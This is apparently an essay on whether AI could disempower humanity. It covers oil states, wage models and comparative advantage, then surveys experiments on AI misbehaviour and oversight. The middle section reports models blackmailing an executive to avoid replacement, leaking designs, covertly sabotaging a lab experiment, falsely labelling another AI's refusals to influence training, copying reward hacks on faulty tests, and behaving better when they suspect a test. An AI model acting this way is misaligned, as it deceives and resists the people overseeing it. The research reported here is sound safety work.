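States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the law. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their subjects. Revenue from AI companies' profits could replace income tax. An obedient machine would fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply rules, and AI systems might draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to follow.

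Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these areas of life can flow in any direction. People usually expect governments to keep companies in check and voters to restrain governments, but tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also weaken people in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money instead of funding it, and it could threaten to stop the payments. If it also policed AI-made media to protect its citizens, it would gain power over what voters hear.

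A ruler with an obedient AI army would still be human, so human dominance over machines would end only if rulers lost influence too. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen as politicians rely on AI advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, and as states that give more power to AI outcompete those that do not.

The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such gradual scenarios share the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption may not hold, because a country with mass unemployment and political unrest might stop building data centres.

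### The test from oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing many people. Kulveit and colleagues cite these "rentier states", most of which rely on oil revenue, as evidence that a government listens less to its citizens when it needs them less.

The political scientist Michael Ross found support for this in 2001, in data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He argued that this was partly because oil lets rulers keep taxes low, hand out benefits and pay for strong security forces. Saudi Arabia, for example, does not tax its citizens' wages, and when protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, its king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners who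 cannot vote do most of the work. Citizens there live well although the state hardly needs their labour, but they have little say in how it is run.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged Ross's conclusion in 2011. They followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, instead of comparing countries with each other. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they grew more reliant on oil and minerals. Oil states may therefore be undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and began to receive most of the money.

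Norway was a stable democracy when oil companies made their first large find there in 1969. It still is one, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Venezuela had held competitive elections since 1958 but lost its democracy this century. The evidence suggests that oil money helps autocrats stay in power and that strong institutions can often, but not always, withstand it.

Oil states test the argument about AI only in part, because oil cannot replace workers or soldiers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the Shah's exports. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the Shah's government fell. Oil had freed him from depending on taxpayers, but he still needed workers and soldiers. A ruler with AI systems might need neither, and oil states provide no evidence of what would happen then.

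### Wages in growth models

Wages measure part of this leverage, since how much employers pay people depends on how much they need them. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks of differing complexity. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage in one holds back the rest.

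Their formula gives the following results for an economy with one unit of labour and four units of machines. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is 0.5. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.56 | 80% |
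| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Wages rise and then fall as machines take over more tasks. When machines can do half the tasks, each of those tasks gets eight units of machine work, while each of the others gets only two units of labour. Labour is scarce, so it earns a high wage. As automation continues, people crowd into the remaining tasks. When machines can do 80% of the tasks, every task gets five units of work, and a unit of labour is worth no more than a unit of machine work.

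The table assumes a fixed number of machines. If their number grows, the remaining human tasks become scarce again and wages rise, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Whether it can depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If they do not, people always have some tasks left, and the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages can rise forever if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18% a year, but they collapse if it shrinks faster.

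Korinek and Suh simulate several futures. When the share of human-only tasks falls by 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow with it. If machines can do every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that period ends. If machines reach that point in five years, wages collapse after about three. If AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones, wages collapse and then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

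If the model also includes an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even when people always have tasks left to do. If society instead reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even after machines are able to do every task.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that machines can do any work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. It separates "bottleneck" work, which growth requires, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live performance may be supplementary. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, because otherwise the fixed number of people would limit the growth of the whole economy. People may still do some supplementary work.

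If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is A × (Q + H), where Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Workers earn the value of the computing that their work saves, and the owners of the computers receive the rest. If H is 100, workers receive half of all income when Q is 100 and 1% when Q reaches 9,900, although their wages have not changed.

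Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before general AI. If they did, a group of workers could leave, set up an economy without AI and earn their old wages, which would raise total output. This cannot happen in his model, because competitive markets already produce as much as possible. The argument requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If the group also needed land or energy, it would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

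Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. In the table, the wage is 1 at both ends but 2.56 in the middle, so workers who start from the middle would lose 61% of their pay by the end. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to stop markets from paying workers what their work is worth.

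Other economists change one assumption and find that people still have a role. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that physical work, such as moving around and handling objects, takes far more computing than mathematics does. If computing power stays limited, people keep the physical jobs and a lasting share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that growth will depend on people checking what machines produce. This is true only while people can check it better or more cheaply than another machine can.

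Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but after general AI "we would not be missed." This matters more for human dominance than wages do. Workers could earn as much as they do now and still have no leverage, because a general strike would harm only the strikers.

### Comparative advantage in numbers

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because typing would take time away from surgery.

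Suppose an hour on a computer chip can produce either medical research worth $100 or bookkeeping that would take a person four hours. The same research would take a person fifty hours, so the chip is better at both jobs. But using the chip to replace one hour of human bookkeeping takes a quarter of an hour, in which it could have produced $25 of research. An employer would therefore pay a person up to $25 an hour for bookkeeping, but only $2 an hour for research.

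Suppose that companies can add as many chips as they like at $2 an hour each. They will keep adding chips until the last one earns only $2 an hour, because other chips are already doing the more valuable research. Using a chip to do an hour of a person's bookkeeping then costs a quarter of $2, or $0.50, and no employer will pay a person more. The person still has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, but earns $4 for an eight-hour day.

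In both cases, the most a person can earn at a task is the value of a chip-hour divided by the human hours it replaces. Ricardo's principle is correct, but it does not establish whether the wage will cover the rent. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith explains that he called plentiful, well-paid work possible, not certain, though he is often cited as promising that wages will be high enough.

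The dispute is therefore about whether computing will stay scarce. An article on the economics website Econlib argues that it will, because people find new uses for computing as it gets cheaper, and because data centres need land, capital and electricity. Thompson and colleagues report that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% in 2015–18. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. Better algorithms can lower wages even while chips are scarce. If a chip-hour could replace forty hours of bookkeeping instead of four, and was still worth $100 when used for research, the most a bookkeeper could earn would fall from $25 to $2.50 an hour.

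Scarce land has the opposite effect from scarce computing, because people need land too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard production function in which output depends on labour, capital and a fixed amount of land. If land receives 10% of income and AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000, wages fall by about half (a factor of 1,000^(−0.1)). Doubling productivity would cancel the fall, so wages could rise for a long time, but technology cannot improve for ever. The essay gives a chance of about one in three that wages fall below what a person needs to survive within twenty years, and two in three within a hundred. These figures are guesses about wages only, and people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

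### What the horse shows

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human labour with what had happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts and ploughs, and they presumably had a comparative advantage in something. But tractors and trucks had made their work worth less than the cost of their feed and stabling, and no economic law prevents the same from happening to human workers.

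An early rise in demand for labour doesn't show that the demand will last. Railways increased the demand for horses during the nineteenth century, because people and goods had to get to and from the stations. Demand fell later, when engines could do the short trips as well. Wages rise and then fall in the same way in Korinek and Suh's model.

The comparison is also weak because a horse can do only a few jobs, whereas a person whose job disappears can usually learn another. People would share the horse's fate only if machines could do nearly everything. Horses also had no power to lose, since they could not vote, buy goods or own land, and people decided how many of them to breed. People who owned the machines could profit from them even if the machines took their jobs.

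### Ownership, law and advice

The main objection to this argument is that people own the machines. In Restrepo's model, almost all income goes to the owners of computing, and if those owners are human, humans still direct the economy. Many people might own very little, but Restrepo suggests that governments could tax the gains or treat computing as public property and share out the returns. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 1999, more than four in five voters rejected a request from politicians to spend some of the fund's earnings on the state budget.

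In one reply, Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that owning capital does not preserve power when the economy changes quickly. He points to the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. But those entrepreneurs were also human, so power stayed with people. For people as a whole to lose out to machines, some wealth would have to serve no person's wishes, for instance because AI systems ran companies that in effect owned themselves.

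Suppose that people and such companies each start with half of all wealth and earn 18% a year on it. The companies reinvest everything, while people spend 5% of their wealth each year. After fifty years, people would be about 450 times richer but would hold only about 10% of the total. The objection therefore holds if every machine's earnings belong to someone who can decide how to use them, but fails if machines can accumulate property for themselves.

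Law could prevent this by barring AI systems from owning anything, and it already protects people's property from theft. But law protects an owner only while someone enforces it. Many foreign oil companies lost their oil fields in the 1970s despite their contracts, because the governments that wanted the fields also controlled the police. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have warned that people might become too weak to defend their property rights against AI. The law's protection would depend on whether courts and armed forces still answered to people, and whether those people could understand the laws that AI systems helped to write.

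AI advisers could help people defend their interests. A tenant with a good AI lawyer could stand up to a large landlord, and a citizen could find out what a thousand-page bill would change. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. But an adviser cannot replace lost leverage. If an employer does not need its workers, they will gain little even by negotiating perfectly. Advisers would protect people who still had votes, property or skills that others needed, if the advisers served their users and not the companies that made them.

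Superior software has also not disempowered its users so far, as AI Impacts points out. A navigation app is much better than most drivers at choosing a route, but the driver still chooses the destination. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier software did narrow tasks and left people in charge of the rest, whereas a general AI could do the rest too.

Past experience with software is a better guide to AI if people keep the ability to manage without it. A driver who dislikes a navigation app's route can ignore it, install another app or read a map. A country that had used AI systems for thirty years to run its power grid, courts and army might have no engineers, judges or officers left who could do the work without them. It would still have the legal right to switch the systems off, but it might not survive doing so.

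## Laboratory experiments on AI systems

Unlike gradual disempowerment, a takeover requires AI systems whose aims conflict with people's. It becomes more likely if people cannot judge the work of systems more capable than they are. Researchers can look for early forms of both conditions by putting existing models in invented situations and counting how often each behavior occurs.

### Blackmail in an invented company

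The best-known experiment of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played an assistant that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the assistant that afternoon.

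Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmailing the executive looked like the only way for the models to prevent their replacement, though nobody told them to do it. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached.

Anthropic varied two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict of goals in which the model had instructions to serve American interests but the company was adopting a more global outlook. In a second scenario, the model could leak a military contractor's secret designs to a rival. Each figure in the table comes from 100 runs.

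| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When Anthropic removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked a document in a single run. So the pressures caused the behaviour, but their effects varied by model. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no goal to protect, which fits Russell's argument that a machine may resist interference simply to complete its objective. Claude Opus 4 usually still blackmailed, even though the emails said that its replacement had the same goals. That looks more like self-preservation, but Anthropic could not rule out faulty reasoning or distrust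 of the emails.

Instructions reduced harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

In another version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. Over 500 runs, the model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

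### Why the rates fell, and what newer models do

Later Claude models blackmail far less often in this scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the original behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Anthropic had taught Claude 4 to behave well almost entirely through ordinary chats, without tools such as an email account. In an unfamiliar scene, the model seems to have continued the story as a fictional AI would. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a similar scene had a name other than Claude.

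A training experiment supports this explanation. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations like those in the test cut the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, a smaller drop than expected. Training on examples that also gave good reasons for declining cut it to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well.

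These results bear on Thorstad's claim that trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases. Training on giving advice carried over well to taking action. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, even though its blackmail rate on the test was near zero. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations if developers trained it on scenarios like the test.

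*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of the blackmail and leak scenarios on newer models. Every model refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, the length limit cut off some answers partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper recommends harder and less public scenarios, because a scenario that every model passes cannot distinguish a safe model from one that has merely read about the test.

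Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote such scenarios and still found failures. In one scenario, the model worked at a fictional AI laboratory and had objected to an experiment on another AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. Eleven other models hid an intervention in only one of their 220 combined runs, though many interfered openly.

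In a second scenario, a company founder asked for help that would conceal a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, while two other models never did. The model was obeying a dishonest person, so the tampering is not evidence that it had an aim of its own.

The laboratory scenario comes closer to the premise about conflicting aims, because the model acted against the people in charge. Its stated reason was a moral objection, not a wish for power. But as in the off-switch game, people cannot correct a system that overrules them because of a mistaken judgment.

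### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In one "sentence" of sixteen signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

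Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, repeats these mistakes. They say this research relies on anecdotes, often lacks comparison conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes models as having beliefs and wishes that the results do not establish. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing.

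Researchers have also reported that models sometimes blocked their own shutdown while completing a series of tasks. Summerfield and colleagues compare this behavior to someone wavering between two desserts after receiving contradictory instructions.

The blackmail experiment stands up well to the first two criticisms, since Anthropic counted outcomes over many runs and included a condition without pressure, but it is more vulnerable to the others. A model instructed to serve American interests may have followed those instructions too far, in a scenario that gave it few other options. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor, whose behavior when playing a gangster does not predict how he behaves at home. The effect of changing Claude's name is consistent with this comparison.

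The experiments still show that threats and conflicting goals can lead these models to take harmful actions. The rates do not show how often models would act this way in ordinary work. Even if a model were only role-playing, the behaviour would not be harmless if it had a real email account, because its threats would reach real people.

A later experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes closer to what the critics asked for. They showed models transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, and asked whether that AI had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant", and only the stated use of the labels varied. When a truthful label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave a false label in 85.6% of attempts. It did so in 16.7% of attempts when "compliant" labels would have that effect instead. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.8 were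 74.4% and 3.3%.

Only the consequence changed, so contradictory instructions or random mistakes cannot easily explain the difference. These models gave answers that served an outcome nobody had asked them to pursue. A stricter definition of compliance sharply reduced the false labels, partly because several models then declined to give any label. Models from other companies rarely mislabelled, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals on subjects that Claude models often treat as moral questions, so the results cannot be used to rank the companies.

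Summerfield and colleagues also doubt that a model has a single character, since people can prompt it to play many roles. Mazeika and colleagues present contrary evidence in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between many outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can fit its choices.

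Some consistency would arise by chance. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would avoid a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, three times in four. With ten outcomes, and so 45 pairs, it would avoid circles about once in ten million attempts. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of more capable models were increasingly coherent, which is hard to explain as random role-play.

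Coherent preferences can still be harmless. A model that always ranked people's instructions first would be consistent, and one that reproduced a typical writer's opinions might be too. A model's stated choices also may not predict its actions. The result therefore makes it more plausible that models will have stable aims, but does not show whether those aims will conflict with people's.

### What happens when models work in groups

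The argument that many copies of an AI could overpower people depends on the copies acting together. In experiments on groups of AI models, the models have strongly influenced each other, though not always in ways that would help them take power.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Vaid studied 20,111 agents across 17 experiments. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

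Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat on the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

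The habit did not last on the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

An accepted cheat suggested to the agents that cheating was allowed and gave them a method that worked, so they could cheat without having a hidden aim. This could threaten human control because many copies of a model may respond to the same bad example in the same way, even if each behaved well when developers tested it alone.

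Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a different weakness in teams. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals, so the models had to decide how much safety to give up. Treating the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would cost $4,000 each, and sending the other 73 home would cost $500 each, for an average of $1,445.

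Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's program. For two less capable models, the gap was five points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer therefore could not predict a team's behaviour from the model's general ability.

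Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the harm or try to fix it, because each had only its own part to finish. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

No agent in these teams was trying to defeat people. The failure resembles the mismatch Chin and colleagues describe, in which each part does its job but the whole system misses its goal. This weakens the idea that copies of an AI would automatically work together in a disciplined way. It also means that people could lose control of a group of AI systems even if none of them sought power.

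In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a belief hostile to people could spread. They set up teams of six programming agents and instructed one agent in each team to spread an idea to the others. The ideas included protecting whales, the moral status of AI, the supremacy of one country, and the liberation of AI systems and their dominance over humans. An agent counted as a convert only if its own notes clearly promoted the idea.

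DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the belief in AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were not. Benign ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed ideas along chains of agents that met only briefly. If each meeting makes a convert with probability p, an idea tends to spread when each convert meets more than 1/p agents, or more than ten if the probability is one in ten. But the ideas often changed as they were passed along. In one chain, the message of AI supremacy softened until an agent was waiting for humans to tell it what to do.

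Papadopoulos and colleagues refined the messages over many rounds of selection, so their results do not show that such a belief would arise on its own. They call the threat real but currently limited. The experiment does show that another agent can lead a model to adopt an aim hostile to people after the model's developers have finished training it.

### Whether weaker judges can check stronger systems

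People can correct an AI's bad behaviour only if they can recognise it. Researchers call the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors "scalable oversight". In an encouraging early experiment, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it.

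In a debate, two equally able AI systems defend opposite answers, and a less able judge decides between them. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models to judge stronger ones. They found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because a consultant defending a false answer has no opponent. When judges could see all the relevant information, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer on their own.

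In the newest results, debate helped human judges more than AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

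After the debate, the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. Combining judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. If judges' errors were independent, a simple majority of 101 people, each right 57.6% of the time, would be right about 94% of the time. Real judges share many mistaken beliefs and may be misled by the same argument, so adding people would help less than this.

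Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. In groups of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

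The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. This explanation is promising, but it is not an established rule because it rests on only five pairings.

A judge can catch an error that it could not have found alone, if someone points it out and the judge can check the objection. The premise that the less able cannot judge the more able is therefore too strong, at least for the gaps in ability that researchers have tested. However, Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work on four oversight games in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

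Debate also depends on rivalry, as second opinions from human experts do. It could fail if AIs protect each other, as models apparently did in Lynch and colleagues' experiment when they falsely labelled another AI's refusal.

### From invented scenes to a future general AI

An AI system may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, unlike a car, whose metal bends the same way in a crash test as on a real road. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. A more able system would probably be better at recognising tests, so a test that finds no bad behaviour may become less reassuring as ability grows.

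Small samples also miss rare failures. A model that misbehaved in one decision out of 10,000 would pass 100 test runs about 99% of the time. If people used it for a million decisions a day, it would misbehave about 100 times a day. High failure rates, on the other hand, can overstate how often models misbehave, because researchers often search for the scenarios that produce the most striking failures. Lynch and colleagues warn that their comparisons between models partly reflect which models they used while developing each scenario.

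Findings about why a model misbehaves are more likely to apply to later systems than measurements of how often it does. The blackmail rates measured in 2025 became outdated within months, but developers learned what to change from the discovery that training in chats did not prepare a model to act with tools. Vaid's results likewise give them a reason to test agents in groups. A general AI might not share the weaknesses of current models, but its developers would know which ones to look for.

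None of these experiments gave a model a realistic chance of taking power. By Grace's reasoning, a weak system might behave well just because an attempt to take power would fail. Researchers could try to convince a more able system that it would succeed, but the test would work only if the system believed them. Behaviour outside such tests is therefore also important evidence, including the four incidents Anthropic found in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

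## Whether AI in use is a tool or an agent

Outside the laboratory, people mostly use AI for jobs they have chosen themselves, such as fixing a program or checking a contract. If that continues, a more able AI would make people more powerful rather than become their rival. This is the tool objection to the claim that general AI would end human dominance. It concerns how people build and use AI, so it is separate from the argument that intelligence brings no drive to dominate.

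### From route planners to services

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a group that worked on the dangers of AI. It gave an early version of the argument that AI can be a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one. Nothing in that process would lead it to trick a driver into taking that route.

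In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would best serve some aim. The tool then shows a person that action, its likely results and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Even a superhuman planner could therefore remain a tool if its makers left out the last step. But the person also has to understand the plan, because approving whatever the planner recommends adds delay and very little control. A driver can see that a route crosses a river where there is no bridge, but few people could find the flaw in a thousand-page plan for a new drug.

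The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), questioned whether a general AI has to be a single agent. Many separate services could together do every kind of cognitive work. One might translate, another design circuits and a third test software, each with a set task, a budget and a deadline. Other services would develop new ones, so the collection could improve quickly even though no part had long-term goals. Some services would be agents, but only in a limited sense, like Bales's program that books a journey and then stops.

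Drexler accepted that people could also use such services to build an agent with broad goals, but he argued that they would not need one to get the benefits of superintelligence. Under his proposal, humans would not face a single rival, but a collection of limited services can still fail as a whole, as the teams of agents did in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment.

### AI as normal technology

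Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society as much as electricity or the internet did, with people still in charge. They call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and think keeping control requires neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. Their forecast covers AI far more advanced than that of 2025. They do not try to predict what comes after that, since nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers either.

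They begin by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think that people owe their power mainly to tools and knowledge, and that AI adds to those tools. So, like Grace, they object to comparing an AI system with an unaided person.

The emphasis on tools and knowledge agrees with the evidence that culture did much to make humans dominant. But an AI agent can also use software, money and other AI systems, so technology adds to its power too. Whether a person using AI has an advantage over an AI agent alone then depends on how much the person contributes. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today the player adds almost nothing.

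Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most work is unlike chess. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limits. Some are limits on computation, which hold people back in chess. Others are in the task itself, as in writing, or in what anyone knows, as in medical research. Faster thinking helps most with the first kind. He and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

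Forecasting shows why such a limit is plausible. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A common measure of error is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an average error of 0.22, and 0.21 of that 0.22 comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

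A small advantage can still decide a contest. If the second forecaster sells tickets for $60 that pay $100 when the event happens, the first can buy them and gain an average of $10 on each. Over thousands of such trades, the better forecaster would end up with most of the money.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, makes a different objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It sees no reason for the limit on forecasting to lie at the human level, since forecasters have kept improving on earlier records. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that they never meant a fixed limit, and that better data and tools, including AI, will improve human forecasts too. Their prediction therefore depends on people continuing to add something AI lacks.

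### How slowly AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work, and each stage takes time. *AI as Normal Technology* recounts that electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not safely let them learn from mistakes on public roads.

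Hospitals also have reasons to adopt AI slowly. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had performed well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Counting users can make AI seem more widespread than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

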